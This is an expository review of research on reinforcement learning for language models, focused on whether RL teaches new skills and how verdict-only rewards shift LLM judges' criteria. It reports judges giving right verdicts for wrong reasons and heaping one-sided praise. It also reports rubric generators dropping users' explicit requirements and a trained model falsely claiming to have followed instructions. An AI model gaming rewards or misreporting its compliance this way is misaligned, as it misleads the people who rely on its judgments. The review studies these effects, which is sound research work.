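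Their comparison with supervised training is more informative. On the dependent searches, a model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73, fewer than the base model. The RL model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others. Imitation, unlike RL, made the agent's searches much more uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, the supervised model tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL model. However, the expert solutions came from annotations in the dataset, and more varied demonstrations might have done less damage.

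In *KARL* (2026), Databricks used RL to train a search agent to find single items that meet many conditions and to write reports from biomedical papers. Databricks reports that the agent also improved on four other kinds of task that were not part of the RL training, including calculations from long financial reports. It presents this as evidence that RL does more than sharpen the base model's existing abilities.

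Memorised answers can't easily explain this kind of transfer, but it doesn't show that the agent has a new skill, because searching well helps in all six tasks. *KARL* also compares the agent with its base model only up to *k* = 16 attempts per question. A base model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. In the maths experiments, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained models.

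### Experiments on combining skills

All of these experiments are limited because nobody knows exactly what the base model had learned in pretraining. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reduced this problem by using an invented task. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model did arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results that wrap around at 11 and made-up symbols in place of the numbers.

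In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a series of steps, and has to find the result. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. In an inversion problem, the model gets the steps and the result, and has to find the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, the number is 10.

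The model can work forward, applying the steps in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Either method can in principle solve both evaluation and inversion problems. But working forward on an inversion problem means carrying an unknown through every step and then solving an equation, and working backward on an evaluation problem is similarly awkward.

Before RL, the model imitated 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and another a random mixture of both. All three then solved roughly 80% of problems of that length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues next applied GRPO to problems with six to nine steps, with eight rollouts per problem and a reward only for the final answer. Accuracy on these longer problems changed as follows:

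| Solutions the model imitated | Problem type | Before RL | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The forward-only model levelled off near 60% overall and the backward-only model near 50%, and neither discovered the method it was missing. The model that had seen both methods reached at least 95%. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to use the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion, and it then kept improving at each.

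Those models failed despite receiving reward. They were right about 11% of the time, little better than the 9% expected from guessing randomly among 11 numbers. If attempts are independent, about 60% of groups of eight still contain a correct answer at that rate, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Hundreds of steps of this training produced no improvement. A pairwise judge that lacks the relevant criterion gets even more of this uninformative reward, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time.

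RL did improve methods that the models already had. The backward-only model got much better at inversion problems, but this gain depended on practising with longer problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the RL on problems of two to five steps, the backward-only model's accuracy on longer inversion problems fell from 38.9% to 25.6%. The model that had seen both methods still improved overall, from 47% to 60%, because it got better at choosing between them.

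Another experiment tested whether RL could teach a model to chain problems together, using the answer to one part in the next. RL greatly improved results on chains of three to five parts for models that had seen two-part chains in their worked solutions. A model that had seen only single problems could solve each part by itself, but RL on the same long chains did not improve its results.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a more positive result in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026). They tested whether a model could work out what invented functions do to a string of characters. The model first learned the functions one at a time. RL then rewarded it for correct answers when one function acted on the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not seen, and also chains of more than two functions, which were absent from the RL training. Supervised training on the same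 data did not have this effect.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, December 2025) is another controlled study. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' summary, RL strengthens existing reasoning patterns and extends them to harder problems when the RL problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining.

### Why the results disagree

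Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their chaining result seems to conflict with Yuan's. The most likely explanation is the size of the gap between what each model could already do and the problems it was trained on. Yuan's models could earn rewards on chains of two, the shortest possible. The model that failed in the arithmetic experiment had never seen a chain and had to start with at least three parts. The multiplication experiments by Huang, Wen and colleagues showed the same dependence on easier problems.

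The starting models may matter too, because imitating 2,048 solutions in a rigid format could make a small model very unlikely to write in any other form, even if it has the necessary skills. Adding two-part chains to the RL problems, but still not to the worked solutions, would help separate these explanations. If the model then learned to chain, the earlier failure would have come from the size of the jump.

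The amount of training explains part of the dispute over pass@k. In the overtraining experiment, the number of newly solved problems peaked early and losses built up later, so testing the same run at different times can support different conclusions. Tang and colleagues also saw growth only early in training. But stopping early can't be a complete solution, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to work in which new abilities seem to emerge from unusually long RL on hard problems. The effect of extra training probably depends heavily on whether it uses problems the model already solves or ones slightly too hard for it.

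Researchers also choose different values of *k*, so a problem that counts as new in one study may count as rare in another. For practical questions about training, the more useful comparison is with the number of attempts RL will make.

Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as "new". Zhai and colleagues count solving any question that the base model failed in all its attempts. Yuan and colleagues count combining known functions in a new way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count only a different method as new, and they consider extending a known method to longer problems an improvement. By their definition, the backward-only model learned nothing new, although its accuracy on long inversion problems more than doubled.

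The experiments show that RL can make a model's rare solutions common, teach it which problems its known methods suit, and extend those methods to longer problems. The evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately is good but less consistent, and some of the combinations must be easy enough to earn rewards early. None of the experiments shows RL alone teaching a model a method or fact whose components it lacked. When a model seemed to need such teaching, it came from a teacher's solutions. However, most of the models were small and most of the training runs were short, so the lack of an example doesn't show that RL alone can't do this.

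This evidence is fairly encouraging for judges that know a criterion but seldom use it, and somewhat encouraging for the sightseeing judge, which only has to combine skills it already has. The closest parallel to the hospital's nurse rule is the forward-only model on inversion problems, which kept receiving rewards for lucky answers but never found the method that would have been rewarded reliably.

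## How rewarding the verdict changes the criteria a judge uses

Pass@10 counts a pair as correct if at least one of ten verdicts is right. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would therefore score 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰) on any set of labelled pairs without applying any criteria.

This makes pass@k on verdicts almost useless for finding out which criteria a judge has. In the landlord example, a base model that never counts the words can score as high as one that sometimes does. A low score would still be informative, because a judge that picks the 70-word summary in all 256 samples has a consistent fault and isn't guessing.

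Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, looked at judges' reasons instead. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning behind right answers to maths problems and behind right verdicts on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences in which the annotators also explained their choices. Faulty reasoning behind a right maths answer was very rare. On HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own right verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge called RM-R1. ("Flawed" here means that the critique shared too little with the annotators' main points, so some of these critiques may have made good points that the annotators left out.)

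Developers of maths models often discard multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Neither is possible in pairwise judging, because the task is to choose between two responses.

### How a criterion spreads when only verdicts count

Suppose a sound criterion appears in 1% of a judge's rollouts and leads to the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other rollouts are right 60% of the time. For simplicity, suppose each round of training samples many rollouts, discards those with wrong verdicts, and retrains the judge to produce the remaining ones in the same proportions.

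Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 use the criterion, and 90 of these survive. Of the other 9,900, 5,940 survive, so the criterion's share rises from 1% to 90/6,030, or about 1.5%. Each round multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so its share reaches 47% after 11 rounds and 57% after 12. After those 12 rounds, the judge's accuracy has risen from 60% to 77%. GRPO's updates differ in size from these, but on average they push in the same direction.

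The criterion does much worse if it has a competitor. Suppose 30% of the rollouts start out relying on a shallow cue, such as picking the response that looks more detailed, and that this cue agrees with the label 85% of the time:

| Round | Sound criterion (90% right) | Shallow cue (85% right) | Other rollouts (60% right) | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 69% | 68% |
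| 5 | 3% | 69% | 28% | 78% |
| 12 | 6% | 91% | 3% | 85% |
| 30 | 16% | 84% | 0% | 86% |
| 60 | 51% | 49% | 0% | 88% |

After 12 rounds, accuracy has risen by 17 points and nine in ten rollouts use the cue. The ratio of rollouts using the sound criterion to rollouts using the cue is still rising, but by only 6% a round (0.9/0.85), so the sound criterion takes 60 rounds to become as common as the cue. Someone tracking only accuracy would probably have stopped training long before that, because accuracy barely changes after round 12.

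The result depends heavily on the training pairs. If the developers had chosen pairs in which the more detailed response was right only half the time, the judge's reliance on detail would have shrunk from the start. But in ordinary preference data, cues like detail often match the labels, and using them takes much less work than checking a response.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones

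In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) devised a measure called rationale consistency, the share of the human annotators' reasons that a judge also gives. They took 1,000 cases from HelpSteer3, covering general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and several languages. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate points and dropped vague ones, such as a remark that one response was better overall. Each case has three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

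The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model matches the points made by human annotators to the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. No reason can match more than one point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. A case's score is the sum of its match scores divided by the number of human points. If the annotators made four points and the judge's reasons match one with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0.5, the case scores 1.5/4 = 0.375. Rationale consistency is the average score over all cases.

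One case shows how two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with a length limit of 100 and the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. Human annotators preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 made three of the annotators' four points, including the missing name and the exceeded limit. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and clearly labelled options. Without checking the ads' length, it also credited B for stating in a heading that they were under 100 characters.

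Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini's accuracy was similar to o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model hides its real goals, which this experiment doesn't test.

### What outcome rewards did to the reasons

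The same team then trained judges from Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108, which means the judge went from matching roughly 1.1 of the 4.4 human points in a typical case to matching about 0.9. With 1,000 cases, sampling error is unlikely to explain this fall. Consistency fell more, from 0.2385 to 0.1677, on creative-writing cases with different annotators, but there were only 207 of those cases.

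DeepSeek-R1 also labelled faults in the individual reasons. The biggest change was in one-sided praise, where a reason compliments one response without comparing it with the other, which rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check against the responses also became more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues think the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it, because training gave it little extra reward for careful checking.

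Two other teams found similar effects. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write several criteria, say which response does better on each, and then give an overall verdict, so they could measure which criteria the judges chose separately from how they applied them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PPO instead of GRPO and counted the correct verdicts whose reasons missed the decisive points in a reference judgment.

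| Experiment | Measure | Before RL | After outcome-only RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Right overall verdicts | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Agreement with human criteria | 30.2% | 27.4% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Right verdicts on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B model | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% |
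| Lai and colleagues, 8B model | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons | 45.8% | 44.6% |

In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the judge's overall verdicts improved after reinforcement learning, but it chose criteria slightly less like the human ones and applied them less accurately. Just before this stage, the judge had been trained to imitate evaluations written by a much larger model, so part of the decline may be the loss of what it had learned from them.

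They also tried rewarding the judge's verdict on each criterion. A separate model evaluated one criterion at a time, without access to the judge's overall verdict, and the judge earned reward for agreeing with that model. Accuracy on single criteria rose to 63.4%. Agreement with the human criteria reached only 28.8%, which was below its starting level, and rose above that level only when the judge also learned from reference rubrics. Rewarding a judge for applying criteria well appears to do little to help it choose better criteria.

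Lai and colleagues' results are less consistent. The 14-billion-parameter judge got worse on all three of their benchmarks, by 7 to 9 points, but the 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed on any of them. Their standard is also further from human judgment, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference judgments and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. On two of the benchmarks, it wrote the references to explain a label it had been given. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, only 1.6% to 5.6% of its right verdicts had reasons that didn't match, the lowest rates of any model. Some of that advantage is probably due to Gemini 3 Pro favouring arguments that resemble its own.

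*R-Align* offers evidence that a judge's reasons affect the model trained with it. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on the paper's benchmarks, but RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each judge supplied the reward for training another model, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares only two judges and they differ in many other ways.

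### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply two rewards:

*R* = *R*(rationale) × *R*(outcome).

The first factor measures how well the judge's list of reasons matches the human points, with more credit for matches near the top. Each matching reason contributes the fraction of reasons up to and including it that match, and the factor is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, this factor is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 ≈ 0.16. The second factor is the usual 1 or 0 for the verdict.

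In the landlord example, a rollout that picks A for its plainer tone would now earn nothing, while the four that counted words would still earn a reward. The sound criterion would also overtake the shallow cue in two rounds instead of 60, if it matches a human point whenever it leads to the right verdict and the matcher wrongly gives the cue the same credit in one right verdict out of 20. The criterion's odds relative to the cue would then grow about 21-fold each round (0.9/(0.85 × 0.05)). The criterion still has to appear in some rollout first, since the reward doesn't show the judge the human points.

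| Measure | Before RL | Outcome reward only | Combined reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| One-sided praise | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 14B model | – | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B model | – | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B model | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
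| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B model | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gain in consistency was large on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data. On creative writing, the judge's consistency ended only 0.014 above its starting point, well within sampling error for 207 cases. There the combined reward mainly prevented the loss of consistency that the outcome reward had caused. Judges trained with the combined reward were also better at training other models. A model that learned from the 30-billion-parameter version scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one that learned from the outcome-only version.

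Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the reward didn't depend on the verdict and the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The combined reward also has a loophole, since adding reasons after the last match can raise it but never lower it. But the consistency test allows only five reasons, so longer lists can't explain the improvement on that test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried a milder version, which gives 1 for a right verdict and a bonus if the critique overlaps enough with the human one. Most of their training pairs had no human critique, so they trained another model to predict the bonus for those. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% with the outcome reward alone to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) When they used the bonus only for pairs with human critiques, the judge did worse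 than with no bonus.

An independent comparison found no advantage for the combined reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two models with each reward and tested them on seven benchmarks. On the smaller model, both rewards averaged 65.9%. On the larger one, the combined reward averaged 66.6% and the outcome reward 67.4%. The combined reward was also slightly behind on HelpSteer3 itself with both models. However, it needs human reasons, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, while the outcome reward used them all. Reaching nearly the same accuracy with a fifth of the pairs suggests that reasons make each pair more useful. A developer with many labels but few explanations may still lose little accuracy by rewarding verdicts alone.

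### Training only the choice of criteria

In most of these experiments the same model chooses the criteria and applies them, so a better verdict could come from better criteria or from applying them better. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, split the work between two 4-billion-parameter models. In their system, ReVeR, a rubric generator reads the user's request and writes about five criteria without seeing any response. The other model, the judge, scores each response by those criteria and can run short Python programs, for example to count words. Liu and Wang applied RL to the generator and kept the judge fixed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the choice of criteria.

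The criteria are either hard rules or principles. Hard rules are explicit requirements, such as writing in Spanish, and are scored 0 or 1. Principles are matters of degree, such as clarity, and are scored from 0 to 100. A response's total is the number of hard rules it satisfies plus its average principle score divided by 101. The principle part of the total is always below 1, so principles decide between two responses only when both satisfy the same number of hard rules.

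Liu and Wang first trained the generator to imitate about 30,000 rubrics from a stronger model, and the judge to imitate that model's evaluations. Together, these steps raised average accuracy on eleven sets of preference pairs from 57.0% to 68.1%. They then applied GRPO to the generator, with five rubrics per request and about 7,100 preference pairs. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the fixed judge gave the preferred response a higher total than the other response, and 0 otherwise, including for ties.

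| Measure | After imitation | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average preference accuracy | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Agreement with expert rubrics (F1), chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Agreement with expert rubrics (F1), instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of hard rules, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of hard rules, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |

Accuracy rose by only 1.0 points overall after RL, with a gain of about 5 points on one set of pairs and a loss of nearly 6 on another. The overall gain shrank to 0.3 points when the judge scored every response five times and averaged the results. Each model had a single training run, so it's unclear whether RL improved accuracy at all. Agreement with the experts fell by much more than accuracy rose, in both precision (the share of the generator's criteria that match an expert's) and recall (the share of the experts' criteria that the generator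 covers).

Many of the criteria that disappeared on instruction-following requests were plain requirements from the user, such as writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters, putting exactly six asterisks before the final summary, or following the rhyme scheme of a limerick. On chat requests, the lost criteria included answering the user's question directly and giving clear steps. The new criteria were mostly about general quality. The word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2% of chat criteria and "engaging" from 0.2% to 2.2%, while "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. Some new criteria were more specific, such as explaining why something is so.

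Ties help to explain the shift. Suppose a user asks for a product description in Spanish under 100 words, and both responses comply. A rubric with only those two hard rules gives each response 2 points, and the tie earns no reward. If the generator adds a principle about being engaging, and the judge scores the responses 70 and 64, the totals become 2.69 and 2.63, so one response wins. Even if those scores were pure noise, the rubric would pick the right response half the time and earn more on average than it would from a tie. The rule about Spanish earns nothing on this pair, although it would be essential for judging a response in English.

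After RL almost every rubric contained at least one principle, and ties fell from 3.5% of pairs to 0.9% on chat and from 4.1% to 1.4% on instruction following. Principles also decided more of the instruction-following pairs, 43% instead of 35%. They decided them badly. The winner was right only 46.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% when hard rules decided. On chat, principles were right 49.5% of the time, about as often as a coin. (They do better across the wider set of benchmarks, where they favour the right response in 58% to 59% of the pairs that tie on hard rules.)

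Avoiding ties probably doesn't explain the whole change. Ties were already rare before RL, at least on these test pairs. On chat, most of the fall in precision came from the principles matching the experts' criteria less often. The shift away from hard rules accounted for only a quarter of the fall on chat, though more than half on instruction following. Giving a tied rubric half a point would remove the incentive to break ties at random and show how much of the change that incentive caused.

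The changed rubrics did little harm when other models learned from them. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% on several benchmarks before training. Under one training method, training with ReVeR's scores raised that average to 57.9% with the imitated rubrics and 57.4% with the RL-trained ones. Under a second method, the averages rose to 56.6% and 57.4%. The two versions were also equally good at picking the best of 16 responses. Rubric-ARM, a rival system, was the most accurate of the other rubric-based judges, but the model trained with it under the second method followed instructions less often than before. Of 541 responses from that model, 56 ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training.

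A good criterion can also fail because the judge applies it badly. In one test case, the user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times, and both systems wrote that requirement as a hard rule. ReVeR's judge ran a program to count the letter, found 16 in response A and 13 in response B, and picked A. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the responses. It decided that only B met the requirement, and it also picked B when the order of the responses was reversed.

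### Reasons to doubt the decline

The case against outcome rewards is weaker than these declines suggest, partly because the verdicts improved. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the outcome reward raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 65.9% on the smaller model and from 63.1% to 67.4% on the larger one. Most of the gain came from benchmarks where careful checking helps. Accuracy rose by 10 and 11 points on RewardBench 2, a broad test, but changed by only +0.6 and −0.4 points on LitBench, which covers creative writing, even though the training data included pairs from the same source as LitBench. This fits the view that an outcome reward improves how a judge applies criteria more than how it chooses them, although Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that application also got worse.

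Human reasons are also an imperfect standard. Annotators write down what they noticed and can miss real faults, so a judge that finds a different but valid fault loses credit. The best models' scores of about 0.4 may partly reflect this. Expert rubrics have the same limitation, since two experts could reasonably list different criteria for the same request. Still, in ReVeR's results, agreement with the experts was associated with higher accuracy on instruction following. The RL-trained version was right on 37% of pairs when its rubric covered none of the experts' criteria and on 72% when it covered three. Agreement and accuracy had no clear relationship on chat.

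Both rationale consistency and the comparison with expert rubrics use a language model to decide what counts as a match, and some of its decisions look too strict. For the request "how to drink water", one expert criterion required specific practical details. The RL-trained generator produced a criterion requiring actionable steps, with posture and breath control as examples, but the matcher counted this as a miss. RL made such examples much more common, and 37.5% of hard rules with an example matched an expert criterion, compared with 48.4% of those without. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from a change in wording.

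A similar problem arises when a judge praises one response without criticizing the other. In a case about a video-game character, the annotators complained that response B lacked a section on unique abilities. The outcome-trained judge praised response A for having all the required sections and got no credit, although it seems to have applied much the same criterion.

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked their matcher by replacing it with a stronger model, and the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983). This shows that the models agree with each other, but not that they agree with people. There is little direct evidence of agreement with people. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared their own matching method with human labels on only 49 critiques. The model they used in training was right on 42 of them, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

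Finally, these measures all assess the reasons a judge writes, which may differ from what determines its verdict. RM-Bench gives some evidence about the verdicts, because it penalises judges that let style outweigh content. If outcome rewards had made judges rely more on shallow cues, their RM-Bench scores should have fallen, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the scores rose from 69.9% to 73.8% for the smaller model and from 65.8% to 72.6% for the larger. The outcome reward may therefore have damaged the judges' explanations more than the criteria behind their verdicts. That would matter less to someone who only needs the verdicts, but it could seriously mislead anyone who reads the explanations to find out which criteria a judge has learned.

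## What the base model leaves inside the trained judge

Some researchers look for a judge's standards outside its written reasons. They study the scores it gives to thousands of possible answers, or its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Both methods suggest that training leaves much of the base model in place. It is less clear how far this limits the criteria a judge can learn.

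### Inherited values

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied scalar reward models, which score responses without writing anything. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and could score every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer. They could therefore find the answers a model scored highest and lowest without guessing them first.

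To measure values, they used a dictionary that sorts words into agency (such as freedom, success and ability) and communion (such as love, family and friendship). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models, with 54 versions of the question. In versions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in versions about the worst thing. Both families scored communion words highly, so the difference is one of emphasis. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

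The same difference appeared in the log probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any reward-model training. It was present in the instruction-tuned models and also in the pretrained models behind them. Christian and colleagues then compared the two families over the whole vocabulary, using the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, it gives

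*R*(*x*, *y*) = β · log(*q*(*y* | *x*)/*p*₀(*y* | *x*)) + a constant for each prompt.

This makes it possible to treat Llama as if someone had trained it from Gemma, and to ask what reward would have produced it. The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*).

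If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is about −0.63. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio nearly four times as large, but its score is practically zero. For the "greatest thing ever" question, Llama most favoured "Freedom" relative to Gemma, while Gemma most favoured "Love", apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

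Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma, still differed from both of the others after training on 106,000 pairs.

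These training runs used small models and LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias. The preference pairs also probably contained little evidence about whether freedom is better than love, and training is unlikely to change the base model's answer to a question the labels don't settle. If so, a few thousand pairs that bear on the question could reduce the bias more than 100,000 that don't.

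These findings are about scalar reward models that learned from preferences by supervised training, not judges that learned to reason through RL. Differences between base models probably persist in RL-trained judges too, because these judges start from the same kinds of base model, and rewarding their verdicts gives them no more information about freedom and love than the same labels give a reward model. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues, who followed language models through RL from human feedback and found that differences between base models narrowed but didn't disappear.

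The effect on verdicts may be different. A judge that writes out its reasoning can apply criteria named in its prompt, and a bias toward the word "freedom" should hardly affect whether it detects a broken word limit. The bias is more likely to matter when the stated criteria don't decide the case, such as when a user asks whether to leave their family for a better job abroad and two equally careful answers recommend opposite things.

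### Looking for errors in activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get its prediction. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. They often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a solution with an error) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

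In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) probed OLMo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model, at 13 checkpoints of its RL training. They planted mistakes in its solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems, for example by adding 3 to a number in an early step, and let the model finish. They then tested whether a probe could detect the mistake from the activations at a later number that depended on the faulty step. For the added 3, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the checkpoints, and the differences were within the margin of error. Results for the other two kinds of mistake, a swapped operator and a wrongly scaled result, changed about as little.

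In a comparison test, a probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but was near chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

This is a small workshop study of one model on one task, and pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL, so the probes could have missed a change before then. There may also have been little room for improvement, because the probes could already detect errors almost perfectly before RL. In a follow-up with more examples for the probe, AUROC averaged 0.933 at the same layer of the network and 0.983 at an earlier layer.

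The model's pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, or from 121 to 124 of the test's 128 problems. Bangera and Gupta take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. By Zhai and colleagues' definition, the rise would count as an expansion, but a gain of three problems is weak evidence for either view.

### Why hard problems take so long to learn

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that RL keeps a model close to its base in a more precise sense. Primacy bias is the tendency to keep relying on whatever a model learned first. To test for it, they approximated each trained model with a straight-line extrapolation from its base:

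*z*(*x*; θ) ≈ *z*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*z*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after training, and *z* is the set of scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. The gradient ∇*z* describes how a small change in each parameter would alter those scores. When the approximation is accurate, the model is in the lazy regime, where training reweights the base model's existing features but hardly changes the features themselves.

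For four publicly released RL-trained models, the KL divergence between each model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.125. For two models trained on worked examples, it was 12.7 and 17.9. The RL-trained models' activations had also changed much less. The models also differ in their data and amount of training, so the contrast may not be due to RL alone.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, this explains why hard problems take so long to learn. In the lazy regime, the more similar the base model's gradients are for two examples, the more an update on one affects the other. If those gradients group examples the way the right answers do, each example helps with many others. Suppose a base model mainly groups discharge letters by how polished they are. An update that favours one letter with a nurse's name will mostly favour other polished letters, and the judge will need many pairs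 to separate the nurse rule from polish.

A test of the idea used image classifiers that had seen some classes much more often than others in pretraining. The more uneven the pretraining, the longer GRPO took to teach the rare classes. Coverage shrank when RL started from a pretrained classifier, but not when it started from random parameters.

A simpler explanation for the slow learning is that rare classes, like hard maths problems, seldom earn a reward. The experiment confirms that hard cases are slow to learn, but it can't show how much of the delay comes from unhelpful features and how much from infrequent rewards.

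Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on all of a set of maths problems, only the easy ones or only the hard ones:

| Training problems | Pass@128, OlympiadBench | Pass@128, Minerva | Pass@128, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

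Training on hard problems kept coverage close to the base model's. Extending this training from 512 steps to 2,048 let the model solve more and more of the problems that the base model had always failed, but it also stopped solving some easier ones, and its total coverage fell. The straight-line approximation also began to fail. Some of the newly solved problems could be sampling noise, but noise would not produce gains that keep growing with training. This is fairly good evidence that RL can teach a model to solve problems its base could not, while making it worse at some it already solved. However, each setting had only one run, and a Llama model trained on hard problems ended below its base on two of the three tests.

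### What unchanged representations would show

A judge can gain a criterion by changing how its existing internal features affect its verdict, without gaining a new feature. Suppose its activations record whether a response is complete and whether it keeps to the word limit, each as 0 or 1. The judge scores a response as 0.9 times completeness plus 0.1 times keeping to the limit. In the landlord example, the long summary wins by 0.9 to 0.1. If training changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the short one wins by 0.6 to 0.4. A probe would detect both features equally well before and after training, even though the verdict reversed.

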